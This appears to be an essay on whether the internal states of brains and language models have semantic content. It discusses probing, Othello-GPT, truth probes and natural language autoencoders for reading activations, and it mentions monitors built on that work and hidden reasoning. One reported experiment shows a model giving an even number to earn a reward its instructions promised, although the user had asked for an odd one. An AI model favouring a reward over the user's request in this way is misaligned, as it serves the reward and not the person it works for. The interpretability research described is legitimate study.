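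Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa think the imprecision is unavoidable for now. Scientists talk about neural representations mainly to explain how nervous systems perceive, remember and decide. They don't yet know whether the explanation will involve single neurons, whole networks or patterns of change over time, and they don't agree on what memory or decision-making is, so they can't yet say which states will count as representations. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa add that the success of deep learning has already made many people reconsider whether representations must be like symbols. But they object to researchers who use the word only for social or professional gain.

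A reader replied to their post that this is a category error rather than imprecision, since no number of correlations will settle what a state is about. Correlations can't settle that, but experimenters can also find out how a system uses a state and what happens when the state doesn't match the world. The defence of ambiguity is convincing as advice about which experiments to run. It helps less with claims like the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, where "representation" has one sense in the evidence and another in the conclusion. Ramsey can accept every experiment that Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa want to protect and still object to such a conclusion.

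### How much of the dispute is about words

Ramsey thinks that calling receptors representations is a mistake about receptors themselves and not only about a word, because people go on to expect receptors to do what representations do. He compares it to thinking that dogs are a kind of cat, which would lead someone to expect the wrong things of dogs. Someone learning English who thinks that the word "dog" refers to cats is mistaken only about the word.

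To see which sort of mistake is at issue, we can drop the word "representation" and check what people still disagree about. An engineer who says that a layer of a network represents whether a word is a noun could say instead that a simple classifier can predict this from the layer's activations. The engineer would lose nothing by the change, and Ramsey would have no objection. Much of the dispute about receptors is also about the word. Ramsey and a neuroscientist can agree about what makes the frog's detector fire, how it affects the tongue and why it evolved, and disagree only about whether to call it a representation.

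One remaining disagreement is about what systems can do. Some states may only pass on an effect, like a firing pin, while others stand in for absent things and take part in comparisons that can expose an error. Experiments can help distinguish them. If a rat's cells run through a route that the experimenter has just blocked, and the rat sets off along it, its out-of-date map helps explain why it took a blocked route. A defender of non-semantic representation would have to find a state that plays this kind of role but can't be out of date or wrong in any other way.

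The other disagreement is between Egan and teleosemanticists, over whether the standard comes from the explainer or from evolution and learning. They could agree about everything the rat's cells did and still disagree about this.

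## The case that AI states have semantic content

A rat's internal map can be wrong about which route is open. Whether anything inside a language model can be wrong about the world is less obvious, because the model may have learned only from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some of a model's internal states can be. If they are right, some of its activations have ordinary semantic content, and we don't need non-semantic meaning to describe them.

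Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Poland. Just before it answers, its activations form a pattern that makes "Warsaw" the most probable next word. This pattern might represent that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, or only that "Warsaw" often follows such questions, or it might represent nothing.

### Getting from text to the world

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything without people to interpret them. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the language model version of this problem the vector grounding problem, because language models compute with vectors, or lists of numbers.

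Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, and they illustrated this with an octopus. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus listens in, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and starts replying. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has no way of connecting the word "coconut" to actual coconuts.

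Linking words to pictures doesn't solve the problem by itself, since we can then ask what makes the pictures about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière turn to teleosemantics instead. They require a state to carry information about something and to have the function of carrying it. The argument that language models can meet both conditions, which reached its final form in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), runs roughly as follows:

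1. People perceive the world and act in it, so the text they write carries information about it.
2. A model trained on that text develops internal states that carry some of the same information.
3. Training keeps some of these states because the information helps the model do its task.
4. So these states have the function of carrying that information.
5. A state with this function misrepresents when the world isn't as the state indicates.

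The link in the second step is indirect, but so are many of our own links to the things we talk about. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it because they have heard or read about it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sees a difficulty here. We often use words for things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence of a coconut nearby. This matters if we expect a model's states to work like a frog's detector, which responds to what is there now, but it matters less for lasting facts like Poland's capital, because many sentences about Warsaw are good evidence for that fact wherever they were written.

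The third step needs more defence. A model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and a prediction succeeds or fails by comparison with text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can have further functions that it performs by predicting tokens, much as a heart circulates blood by contracting. Whether any of these functions concern the world depends on how developers trained the model.

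### Fine-tuning for accuracy

The simplest case is a model that developers have fine-tuned to be accurate. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's toy example, judges see two answers to a question and choose the more truthful one. A method called direct preference optimization then adjusts the model's connections. For a preferred answer *a* and a rejected answer *b*, it reduces the quantity

loss = −log σ(β [log(*p*(*a*)/*p*₀(*a*)) − log(*p*(*b*)/*p*₀(*b*))])

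Here *p* is the probability that the model now gives a particular answer, and *p*₀ is that probability before this stage of training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. The loss falls when *a* gains probability relative to *b*.

If the judges prefer "Warsaw" to "Kraków" because Warsaw is the capital of Poland, training strengthens the states that lead to "Warsaw" for the same reason. Whether those states succeed then depends on facts about Poland, not just on text. A model that often makes things up can still have states whose function is to carry information about capitals, just as a frog's detector keeps its function when it fires at a pellet.

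The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a fairly minor procedure and that models are impressive without it, so it would be odd if fine-tuning gave them content they otherwise lacked. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters. Some very simple animals have states with content, and a complex system could produce impressive outputs without having any such states.

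A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 post on The Brains Blog raised a worry about simple machines. Engineers also tune the controller that keeps a device at a set speed or temperature, keeping the settings that work. If that is enough for content, even simple machines have it. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that content doesn't require much. They say neurons in the visual cortex can represent edges without understanding them, and they claim no more than that for language models. But their argument won't persuade someone who agrees with Facchin that we shouldn't call a thermostat's metal strip a representation.

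### Why next-token training is the weaker case

Training on text alone might also favour states that carry information about the world, because they make prediction more efficient. With 200 countries and 1,000 ways to state a country's capital, a model could memorise all 200,000 sentences, or learn the 200 capitals and the 1,000 phrasings separately, which is only 1,200 items. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this kind of pressure leads networks to track the facts behind the text. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, whose activations encode the state of the board. They make the claim only for limited domains, since a board game, unlike most conversation, has fixed pieces and rules.

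This case is weaker because next-token training compares the model's output only with text. Suppose 70% of the sentences that name Australia's capital in the training text give Canberra, and 30% give Sydney. A model that matches these proportions has an average loss of

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits

A model that gives Canberra 99% and Sydney 1% is closer to the truth, but it does worse:

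−0.7 log₂ 0.99 − 0.3 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 2.00 bits

So training would push the second model away from the truth. The model could still have a state for the real capital. Williams imagines a model that starts from the real capitals and then adjusts its answer to imitate a writer who is bad at geography. But another model could make the same predictions by storing only which words go together, and training would reward both equally.

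### Cameras, bodies and alien contents

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model can represent the world without a camera or a body, because fine-tuning for accuracy can give semantic content to the states of a model that handles only text.

They also think neither is sufficient. The model CLIP, for example, learns to match images with captions. Its training rewards only correct matches, so they doubt that its states represent anything in the world. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps, and a separate system moves a robot. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so having a body adds nothing to what the model's states represent.

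A body does make a difference if the system is trained using it. In their Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from images, language and movements together. Training keeps some of their internal states because those states help a robot achieve the right result.

The same post raises the possibility that a model's contents are partly or wholly alien. Training keeps whatever helps with prediction or reward, and that may not match any human concept. For instance, the Warsaw pattern might track some mixture of being a capital, being famous and being a common quiz answer. Researchers who labelled it "capital of Poland" would then be wrong about its content, but the pattern would still have content. Alien content is semantic if there are conditions under which the state is accurate, even if no human language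 has a word for that content.

### Truth or approval

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, examines what the training of a language model selects for. A frog goes hungry when its detector misfires, but a model isn't penalized for a false answer if the rater believes it. Cojocariu concludes that fine-tuning selects for text that satisfies people who are in contact with the world, and that this doesn't put the model itself in contact with the world.

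The formula for preference training supports part of this objection, because it depends only on which answer the judge chose and contains no term for truth. Suppose raters judge answers about 100 capitals, and they are right about 95 but share a mistaken belief about each of the other five. A state that tracks the real capitals would produce 95 answers the raters approve, while a state that tracks the raters' beliefs would produce 100. If the model can learn either one, training will favour the state that tracks the raters' beliefs.

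A teleosemanticist can point out that a signal can have a function without being perfectly reliable, as the beaver's splash does. But false alarms didn't help to preserve that signal, and swallowing pellets didn't help frogs survive, whereas the raters' five mistakes do help to preserve a state that matches them. When truth and approval differ, approval better explains why the state is there. They differ less when a program checks the answer, for example by running the model's code, though even then training selects for passing the check.

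This objection is a good reason to doubt that the Warsaw pattern is about Poland. But if selection is enough for content, the pattern still represents something, perhaps that raters will accept *Warsaw* or that *Warsaw* is the likely next word. Either claim can be false, so either would count as semantic content.

Cojocariu goes further and denies that selection by raters is enough to give a model's states content. The frog that has the detector is also the one that eats or starves, but a language model's standard comes from people. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this because they separate how a model's states got their content from whether they have any.

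Cojocariu also distinguishes having causes in the world from being coupled to it. A frog's detector stops firing when the fly is removed, but a language model keeps using the word "fire" as before, whatever is burning. He imagines settlers on Mars who have brought a model trained on Earth, which he calls "a map of Earth carried to Mars." Their own language changes with their surroundings, but the model keeps recommending that they step outside for fresh air.

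The comparison helps his opponents, because a map of Earth is still about Earth. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant makes a similar point about someone who tries to find their way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon. The person is misusing the map, but it still represents Lisbon. Human memories also lack the frog's kind of coupling to their subjects. If someone hasn't heard that a country has moved its capital, their belief about the capital is outdated but still meaningful.

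Building on Hutto and Myin's account of basic minds, Cojocariu thinks the main thing language models lack is a history of encounters that matter to the one who has them, like a child's encounters with cats before she learns the word "cat". It may well be true that nothing matters to a language model in that way, but it doesn't follow that the model's states can't be false.

### Whose mistake it is

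A wrong answer might be an error only by our standards. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between "John" and "Steve", discusses this problem for researchers who study the insides of networks. Suppose a network's horse pattern responds one night to a cow. We call this a mistake because we want the pattern to pick out horses, but "horse or cow at night" fits the pattern just as well, so the disjunction problem returns. Steve makes the same point about a language model that writes that the earth is flat. We count the model as wrong, as we would a false sentence in Wikipedia, but by its own standards it may be predicting the next token perfectly well.

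John argues that most methods for interpreting networks look for patterns that correlate with something. If a pattern that represents horses sometimes activates wrongly for other things, these methods will make it look like it represents a strange mixture of things. To tell these two cases apart, researchers need to know what training optimised the pattern to do.

Commenters on the dialogue doubted that history could settle this. One pointed out that cows at night may never have come up during training, so nothing selected against responding to them. Another suggested checking the network's predictions. If it predicts that turning on a torch will reveal a horse, and the torch reveals a cow, the network was wrong, whatever its history. This is a good test for a robot with a camera. A text-only model can compare its predictions only with more text, so the test would show that it had wrongly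 predicted what somebody would write.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, sets a stricter condition. For the kind of representation Wu has in mind, the system's own organisation must register the failure, and an observer's judgement isn't enough. Training for accuracy doesn't guarantee this. It can give the Warsaw pattern a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but the model may be unable to detect when the pattern fails to meet it. A frog that swallows a pellet could also be unable to detect its error. A model that detects a contradiction halfway through an answer and corrects it comes closer to meeting Wu's condition.

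### An identical network with no history

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained model. They call it Swamp LLM, after Davidson's Swampman. Like the trained model, it answers "Warsaw", but they hold that its Warsaw pattern represents nothing, because no training selected it. Even a little fine-tuning would start to give its states functions.

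In another version, the second network reaches the same numbers through next-token training alone. Any state that gets its content from fine-tuning in the first network therefore lacks that content in the second. Ordinary copies aren't a problem for the theory, because a model copied to another server has its numbers as a result of the original's training.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether language models could be just as successful without this kind of grounding. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view they could, since Swamp LLM gets exactly the same questions right. This makes it harder to say what content explains. We might say that the trained model gets Poland's capital right because it represents it correctly, and gets Australia's wrong because it misrepresents it. But Swamp LLM gives the same right and wrong answers without having any content.

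A defender can reply that only the trained model's success has an explanation, because Swamp LLM's success is pure luck. That is true of how each network got its abilities, but both networks now work in the same way. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises a related worry that reference looks too thin if it is only a historical chain from a model's output, through its training data and human speech, to an object.

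### Functions from deployment

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference proposal, bases a system's functions on how people use it now. If people design, deploy or use a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its function, even if its makers trained it only to predict tokens. The function of a part of the chatbot is whatever that part does to help answer them.

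A part can have a function even if nobody knows what it does. The ancient Romans made a concrete that is unusually durable in seawater. Minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have known this, but they wanted their concrete to survive in the sea, so on this view the minerals had the function of forming the plates. Similarly, if the Warsaw pattern helps a chatbot answer questions by carrying information about Poland's capital, then carrying that information is its function. If it carries the wrong information, it malfunctions, and so misrepresents.

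The proposal gives Swamp LLM's states content as soon as someone uses it for a task. It also suits researchers who care more about why a model fails at its current task than about how it learned. The drawback is that content changes with the task. Suppose a novelist uses the same model to write a story in which Kraków is still the capital. A pattern that makes "Warsaw" more likely now hinders the task, although nothing inside the model has changed.

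Different people may also use one model for conflicting purposes at the same time. Ruyant's example of a map of Lisbon suggests looking at norms of appropriate use rather than at what a particular user is trying to do. But when Ruyant applies this idea to language models, they turn out to represent a class of appropriate text rather than the world directly.

Content that comes from deployment depends on people, so it isn't quite as independent as Harnad wanted it to be. But it isn't a gloss in Egan's sense, because the people who deploy a chatbot give it a purpose, and whether the Warsaw pattern serves that purpose doesn't depend on anyone finding and describing the pattern.

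### Capitals or words

Williams starts from structural correspondence. In a 2024 experiment that Williams discusses, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick gave a model the example of France and Paris and asked it for the capital of Poland. At certain layers, the model added a vector to its activations that changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw." When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, the right capital often became more likely, such as Beijing for China. Adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases. The result suggests that the model uses a relation between activations, which is part of what exploiting a structure requires.

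It remains unclear whether the structure corresponds to the world or to text. Warsaw is the capital of Poland, but the words "Warsaw" and "Poland" also occur together in text. A model could rely on the match with text, in which case the match with the world would be a side effect. Williams argues that the answer depends partly on what counts as success, which depends on training. Success for a model trained only on text is producing a probable continuation, while for a model fine-tuned to be truthful it includes getting the facts right.

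Williams proposes an experiment to separate the two structures. Researchers could alter a model's activations to match real capitals more closely, or to match common word pairs such as "Australia" and "Sydney" or "Nigeria" and "Lagos", and see which change improves performance. Chen and colleagues did something similar in 2023 by pushing two models' activations away from a city's true latitude and longitude. The models became worse at naming the city's country. But neither model was trained with human feedback, so Williams thinks the researchers should have scored the answers on how probable they were rather than whether they were true. The researchers also didn't test a rival structure based on words.

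### What the Warsaw pattern means

Williams also imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, and that for a while hardly anyone hears about it. People go on writing that the capital is Warsaw, and the model goes on answering "Warsaw". The accounts disagree about whether the pattern behind that answer is now wrong:

| Account | What the pattern represents | Is it wrong after the move? |
|---|---|---|
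| Coelho Mollo and Millière, after fine-tuning for accuracy | Warsaw is Poland's capital | Yes |
| The same account, after next-token training alone | Poland's capital, if training selected a state for the fact; otherwise at most a pattern in text | Only if it represents the capital |
| Selection for approval | Raters will accept "Warsaw" | No, until raters hear the news |
| The same account as in the first row, for Swamp LLM | Nothing | It can't be |
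| *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* | Poland's capital, if people use the model for facts and the pattern helps by tracking them | Yes, for that use |
| Williams | A place in whichever structure the model exploits, capitals or words | Only if it exploits the structure of capitals |
| Cojocariu | Nothing in the world; it reflects how people use the word | Not about Poland |
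| Egan | Whatever a useful gloss assigns to it | Yes, if the gloss is "capital of Poland" |

Experiments on a network can help show whether it relies on facts about capitals or on patterns in words, but they can't show whether content comes from training, deployment or a gloss, because the trained model and Swamp LLM would respond identically to every intervention.

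## What interpretability experiments show about meaning

The rival accounts of where content comes from all depend on facts that experiments can establish, such as what a state responds to and how later layers use it. Grammar is a simpler example than Poland's capital. When a language model reads "The keys to the cabinet", some of its activations may represent that the subject is plural. Whether "keys" is plural is a fact about the sentence, so we can study this case without first deciding whether a model trained on text has any connection to actual keys.

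### Singular or plural

The next word after "The keys to the cabinet" should be "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Researchers test a model by comparing the probabilities it gives to "are" and "is". Millière and Buckner report that modern models are good at choosing the right verb form. Even models trained only on text in which each verb stands next to its subject can get the verb right when many words separate them. So something in the model tracks the subject's number or a closely related property.

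To find the vehicle, researchers train a probe. If *h* is the list of activations at the word "cabinet", a simple probe learns a list of weights *w* and predicts "plural" whenever

*w* · *h* > 0

Suppose the probe is right 95% of the time on new sentences, half of which have plural subjects. This result shows only that the activations carry information about grammatical number. If almost every plural noun in the test ends in "s", the probe may only be detecting the "s", which researchers can check with words like "children" and "lens". The model may also not use the information the probe detects. And if the probe outputs "singular" for "keys", the probe is wrong, but nothing so far makes this the model's mistake.

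An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. To erase it, researchers can remove the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction:

*h*′ = *h* − ((*w* · *h*) / (*w* · *w*)) *w*

For example, a toy network might have two activations, *h* = (3, 1), and a probe with weights *w* = (1, 1). The probe's reading is 3 + 1 = 4, so it predicts "plural". The formula subtracts 2 from each activation, which leaves (1, −1) and a reading of 0. Subtracting 4 from each original activation instead gives (−1, −3) and a reading of −4, so the probe predicts "singular" as strongly as it first predicted "plural".

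Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment in which Karim Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model's verb agreement got worse. This is evidence that the model exploits the information, but agreement would also get worse if the activations were only a causal mediator, like a switch that the noun sets and the verb depends on.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 that activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the property. Researchers can look for misrepresentation in the model's own mistakes. Suppose a model reads 1,000 sentences like the one about the keys, all with plural subjects, and prefers the wrong verb in 100 of them:

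| Verb the model prefers | Probe reads "plural" | Probe reads "singular" |
|---|---|---|
| "are" (right) | 880 | 20 |
| "is" (wrong) | 15 | 85 |

In 85 of the 100 mistakes, the vehicle has the wrong value. If the researchers change the value to "plural" in those sentences and the model then gives "are" the higher probability in most of them, the wrong value was probably causing the mistakes. In the other 15, the value is right, so the mistakes have another cause.

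Mario Giulianelli and colleagues did something similar in 2018 with an older type of network that reads one word at a time. When the network chose the wrong verb form, probes often detected the wrong grammatical number in its activations well before the verb. Pushing the activations towards the right number improved its choices.

This is about as close as an experiment can come to showing misrepresentation, but Facchin's firing pin would pass the same test, because holding the pin back would stop a dropped gun from going off. One difference is that the model may use the subject's number for several purposes. After "The keys to the cabinet", the number also determines whether the next sentence should use "they" or "it". If changing one value changes both the verb and the pronoun, then reading that value as "the subject is plural" predicts more of the model's behavior than reading it as "prefer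 *are*".

The test also assumes a standard by which "are" is correct. On a teleosemantic view, that standard comes from training on mostly grammatical text, while Egan would say it comes from the researchers' choice to study grammar.

### A board inside a network

The most famous tests of this kind are on Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns to place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network, on 20 million randomly generated games, written as lists of moves. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. For a second network, Li's team left out of the training data every game that began with a particular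 one of the four possible opening moves. This network made illegal choices only 0.02% of the time in games that began with that move, so memorising games can't explain the result.

Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified about a fifth of the squares. More flexible probes misclassified only 1.7%, compared with roughly a quarter when the same kind of probe read an untrained network.

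The researchers then changed the activations so that the probe read a different disc on one square, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.7 errors without the change and 0.12 with it. The method worked just as well for boards that cannot arise in a legal game, which is strong evidence that the network uses the state of the board to choose its moves.

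Later in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg corrected the original labels. They found that linear probes work well after all if they are trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The network plays both sides, so it is useful to record whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white might have concluded that the network barely represented the board.

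*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, found that the network computes the state of the board using many separate rules, each covering a small part of it. For example, a neuron may respond when someone has just played a particular square and certain neighbouring squares are occupied, and then help update the discs in that line. The network doesn't seem to have learned one general procedure for trapping discs.

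This counts against saying that the network understands the rules of Othello as a person does. The network may still represent the board, since someone could fill in an accurate map using hundreds of rules of thumb. But the comparison with a map becomes weaker. On Artiga's stricter reading, a system exploits a structure only if it uses the relations between its states, and a network with many local rules may use those relations only within small areas. Such a network should also make mistakes in positions that its rules don't cover, and researchers could test these natural mistakes.

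### Labels that fit the data but not the state

A probe can pass its original tests and still be mislabelled. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to detect from a model's activations whether a sentence was true. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tried probes of this kind on negated sentences. A probe trained on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" should also classify "Paris is not the capital of Italy" as true if it detects truth. The probes generalised badly, and some did no better than guessing.

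Levinstein and Herrmann also criticised a method that needs no examples labelled true or false. It searches the activations for a feature that takes opposite values for a sentence and its negation. Truth fits this pattern, but so do other properties, such as whether most people would agree with the sentence.

In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained why negation causes trouble. They found that truth affects activations along two directions. One works in the same way for all sentences, while the other reverses when a sentence contains a negation. Suppose that truth moves the activations by 1 along the general direction and by 1.2 along the reversing one. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns to use both, so it gives true sentences these scores:

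Affirmative: 1 × 1 + 1.2 × 1.2 = 2.44

Negated: 1 × 1 − 1.2 × 1.2 = −0.44

The negative score makes the probe classify a true negated sentence as false. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences lets researchers isolate the general direction, and a classifier that Bürger and colleagues built on this finding was 94% accurate. The activations therefore had a systematic structure, but "truth" was too simple a description of what the first probes had found. The probes may still be tracking popular opinion, because nearly every true statement in such tests is also widely believed.

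Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. They break a network's activations into simpler features. A language model then usually writes a label for each feature, and the label is scored on how well it predicts when the feature will be active. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues applied this process to networks with random weights. In many settings, the labels scored about as well as those for trained networks.

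Some features of a random network will correspond to particular words, because the text that goes into it is still orderly and the same word always enters as the same numbers. These features carry information, but training hasn't selected them for anything. Unlike Swamp LLM, the random network also can't do anything useful that its features might explain. Heap and colleagues recommended running the same analysis on a random network as a routine control and measuring how abstract the features are. Abstractness matters because a feature for sarcasm would be harder to get from a random network than a feature for "the".

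Tests that intervene on a network can also be too easy to pass. In a common version, researchers propose an algorithm with a step such as "store whether the subject is singular or plural" and match that step with some of the network's activations. They then copy those activations from a run on one sentence into a run on another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if there is no limit on how complicated the matching can be, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm, which extends Newman's objection from static structure to causal tests. They also obtained a perfect score for random networks that couldn't do the task.

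The problem has sources other than complicated matching. Also in 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied very small networks trained on logical functions. They found several circuits that could explain the same behaviour, and several algorithms that passed the causal tests for the same network.

One reply is to allow only simple ways of matching, such as directions in the space of activations. Each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can easily use information that the previous layer stored as a direction. But a network might also store information in more complicated ways, as Li's first probes seemed to suggest. Atticus Geiger, Harding and Thomas Icard argued in 2025 that such questions are best approached through generalisation and prediction. A very flexible mapping may itself be doing the calculation attributed to the network, in which case there is no reason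 to expect the mapping to work on new kinds of input.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require an explanation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, and they think there is one ideal explanation to aim for. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* rejects the search for a single true way to divide a network into parts, since a biologist can explain the same animal in terms of organs or cells.

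The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A network can be correctly described both in terms of a state that stores grammatical number and in terms of neurons. But if one algorithm stores the subject's number and another only counts the nouns that end in "s", they make different predictions about "children", which is plural but doesn't end in "s". When two algorithms agree on every test anyone can think of, choosing between them is like choosing between "Paris" and "capital of France" as labels for an activation.

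### Turning activations into sentences

A probe answers only the question that researchers train it to answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that needs no question. It uses two adapted copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, takes the activations at a single layer and token and writes a few short passages about them. The other, the reconstructor, sees only those passages and tries to recover the original numbers. The score is

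1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The tools for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The text stays readable because both copies are first trained on summaries written by another Claude model, and the verbalizer loses reward if it strays too far from their style. That other model was asked what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at a given point in the text, so the tool's tendency to describe thoughts comes partly from this initial training. This is a reason for caution about the statement in Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), that activations "encode Claude's thoughts."

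The tool has nevertheless led researchers to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. References to Russian kept appearing in the verbalizer's text long before the model wrote any Russian, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. Researchers then found faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

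Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether editing the verbalizer's text would change the model's behaviour. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the verbalizer's text suggested that the model planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". They rewrote the text to be about a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

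In another experiment, a user asked for an odd number while the system's instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number. After the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and adjusted the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the text captured a belief that influenced the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the model might respond the same way if its internal state represented its instructions or were just a tendency towards a certain output.

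They object mainly to using reconstruction as a test. Suppose the verbalizer writes that an internal state responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right numbers, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score. Šekrst and Geld compare this with calling Texas "the Lone Star State", which identifies Texas but doesn't explain how a model gets from Dallas to Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An earlier experiment on that question tested what an internal state did as well as identifying it. Researchers replaced a model's Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

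In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) measured how much reconstruction depends on details. For a publicly released tool of this kind, Dingeto made 1,517 specific claims false, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction clearly worse. The true figure is higher, because the test often misses information known to be there. Still, paraphrasing did little to worsen the reconstruction, while hiding the content words made it much worse, so the score seems to depend mostly on the general topic.

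That fits the mistakes Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found. Given a passage about Korean royal records, the verbalizer might name a source the passage didn't mention. Its claims were more often right when they concerned themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported details increased with training in other models, even as the text became more useful for predicting what those models would do.

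A more basic worry is that the verbalizer ignores the model's processing and just rewrites the text the model is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the tool on models trained to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. The verbalizer's text included the word at 14% to 27% of positions. Copying the text couldn't have produced the word, though guessing from the hints might have.

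Anthropic's interpretability team is now relying more on such tools. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had moved from trying to understand every mechanism in a network to safety research that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. The mechanisms have proved hard to explain completely, while turning activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on this work. Lindsey considers the tools promising but not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

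The change came partly because models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less than it used to. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift towards practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

### What would make a translation correct

If activations have semantic content, a correct translation has to be accurate under the same conditions as the activation, so a correct translation can be false. Suppose a model reads "The keys to the cabinet" and its activations wrongly have the value for a singular subject. A verbalizer that writes "singular subject" has translated the activations correctly, even though the subject is plural. If it wrote "plural subject" instead, readers would get a correct description of the sentence but miss the model's mistake.

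Researchers usually check the verbalizer's text against what the model was reading, but this check can't distinguish an invented detail from a faithful report of the model's error. Many of the false details are probably inventions, since Dingeto found that much of the specific information was missing from the activations. But the difference matters if researchers use the same check for training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a reward for verifiably true claims and a penalty for verifiably false ones. This made the text much more accurate about what the model had read. But in the keys example, the same reward would favour "plural subject", the wrong translation.

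To avoid this, researchers need a check on the activation that doesn't depend on the verbalizer. Dingeto proposes training the model so that chosen information stays easy for a probe to read. In a small language model trained this way, an independent probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. When the model is wrong about the sentence, though, researchers would have to check whether a claim matches what the activation represents rather than whether it is true of the sentence. They could test this by changing the activation and seeing which verb the model chooses.

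If content is a gloss, a translation is correct when it fits the causal facts and suits the reader's purpose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give similar advice for using the tool, recommending that people read for recurring themes and confirm anything important by another method. By this standard, the text about Russian was a good translation because it led researchers to the faulty data, even if some of its details were invented.

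Bazzani and Mossing's tests fit this view well because they measure how much the text helps an auditor. In one test, a small model tried to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. It usually did better when it read the verbalizer's descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays. The activations evidently carry information that the model can't easily report, which is useful to know whether or not they represent the writer's native language.

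Another test measured whether the tools could tell if a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The tools improved early in training and then stopped improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. With longer training, the text described some kinds of mathematical reasoning less well, although reconstruction kept improving. So reconstruction is a poor guide to whether a translation is useful or true.

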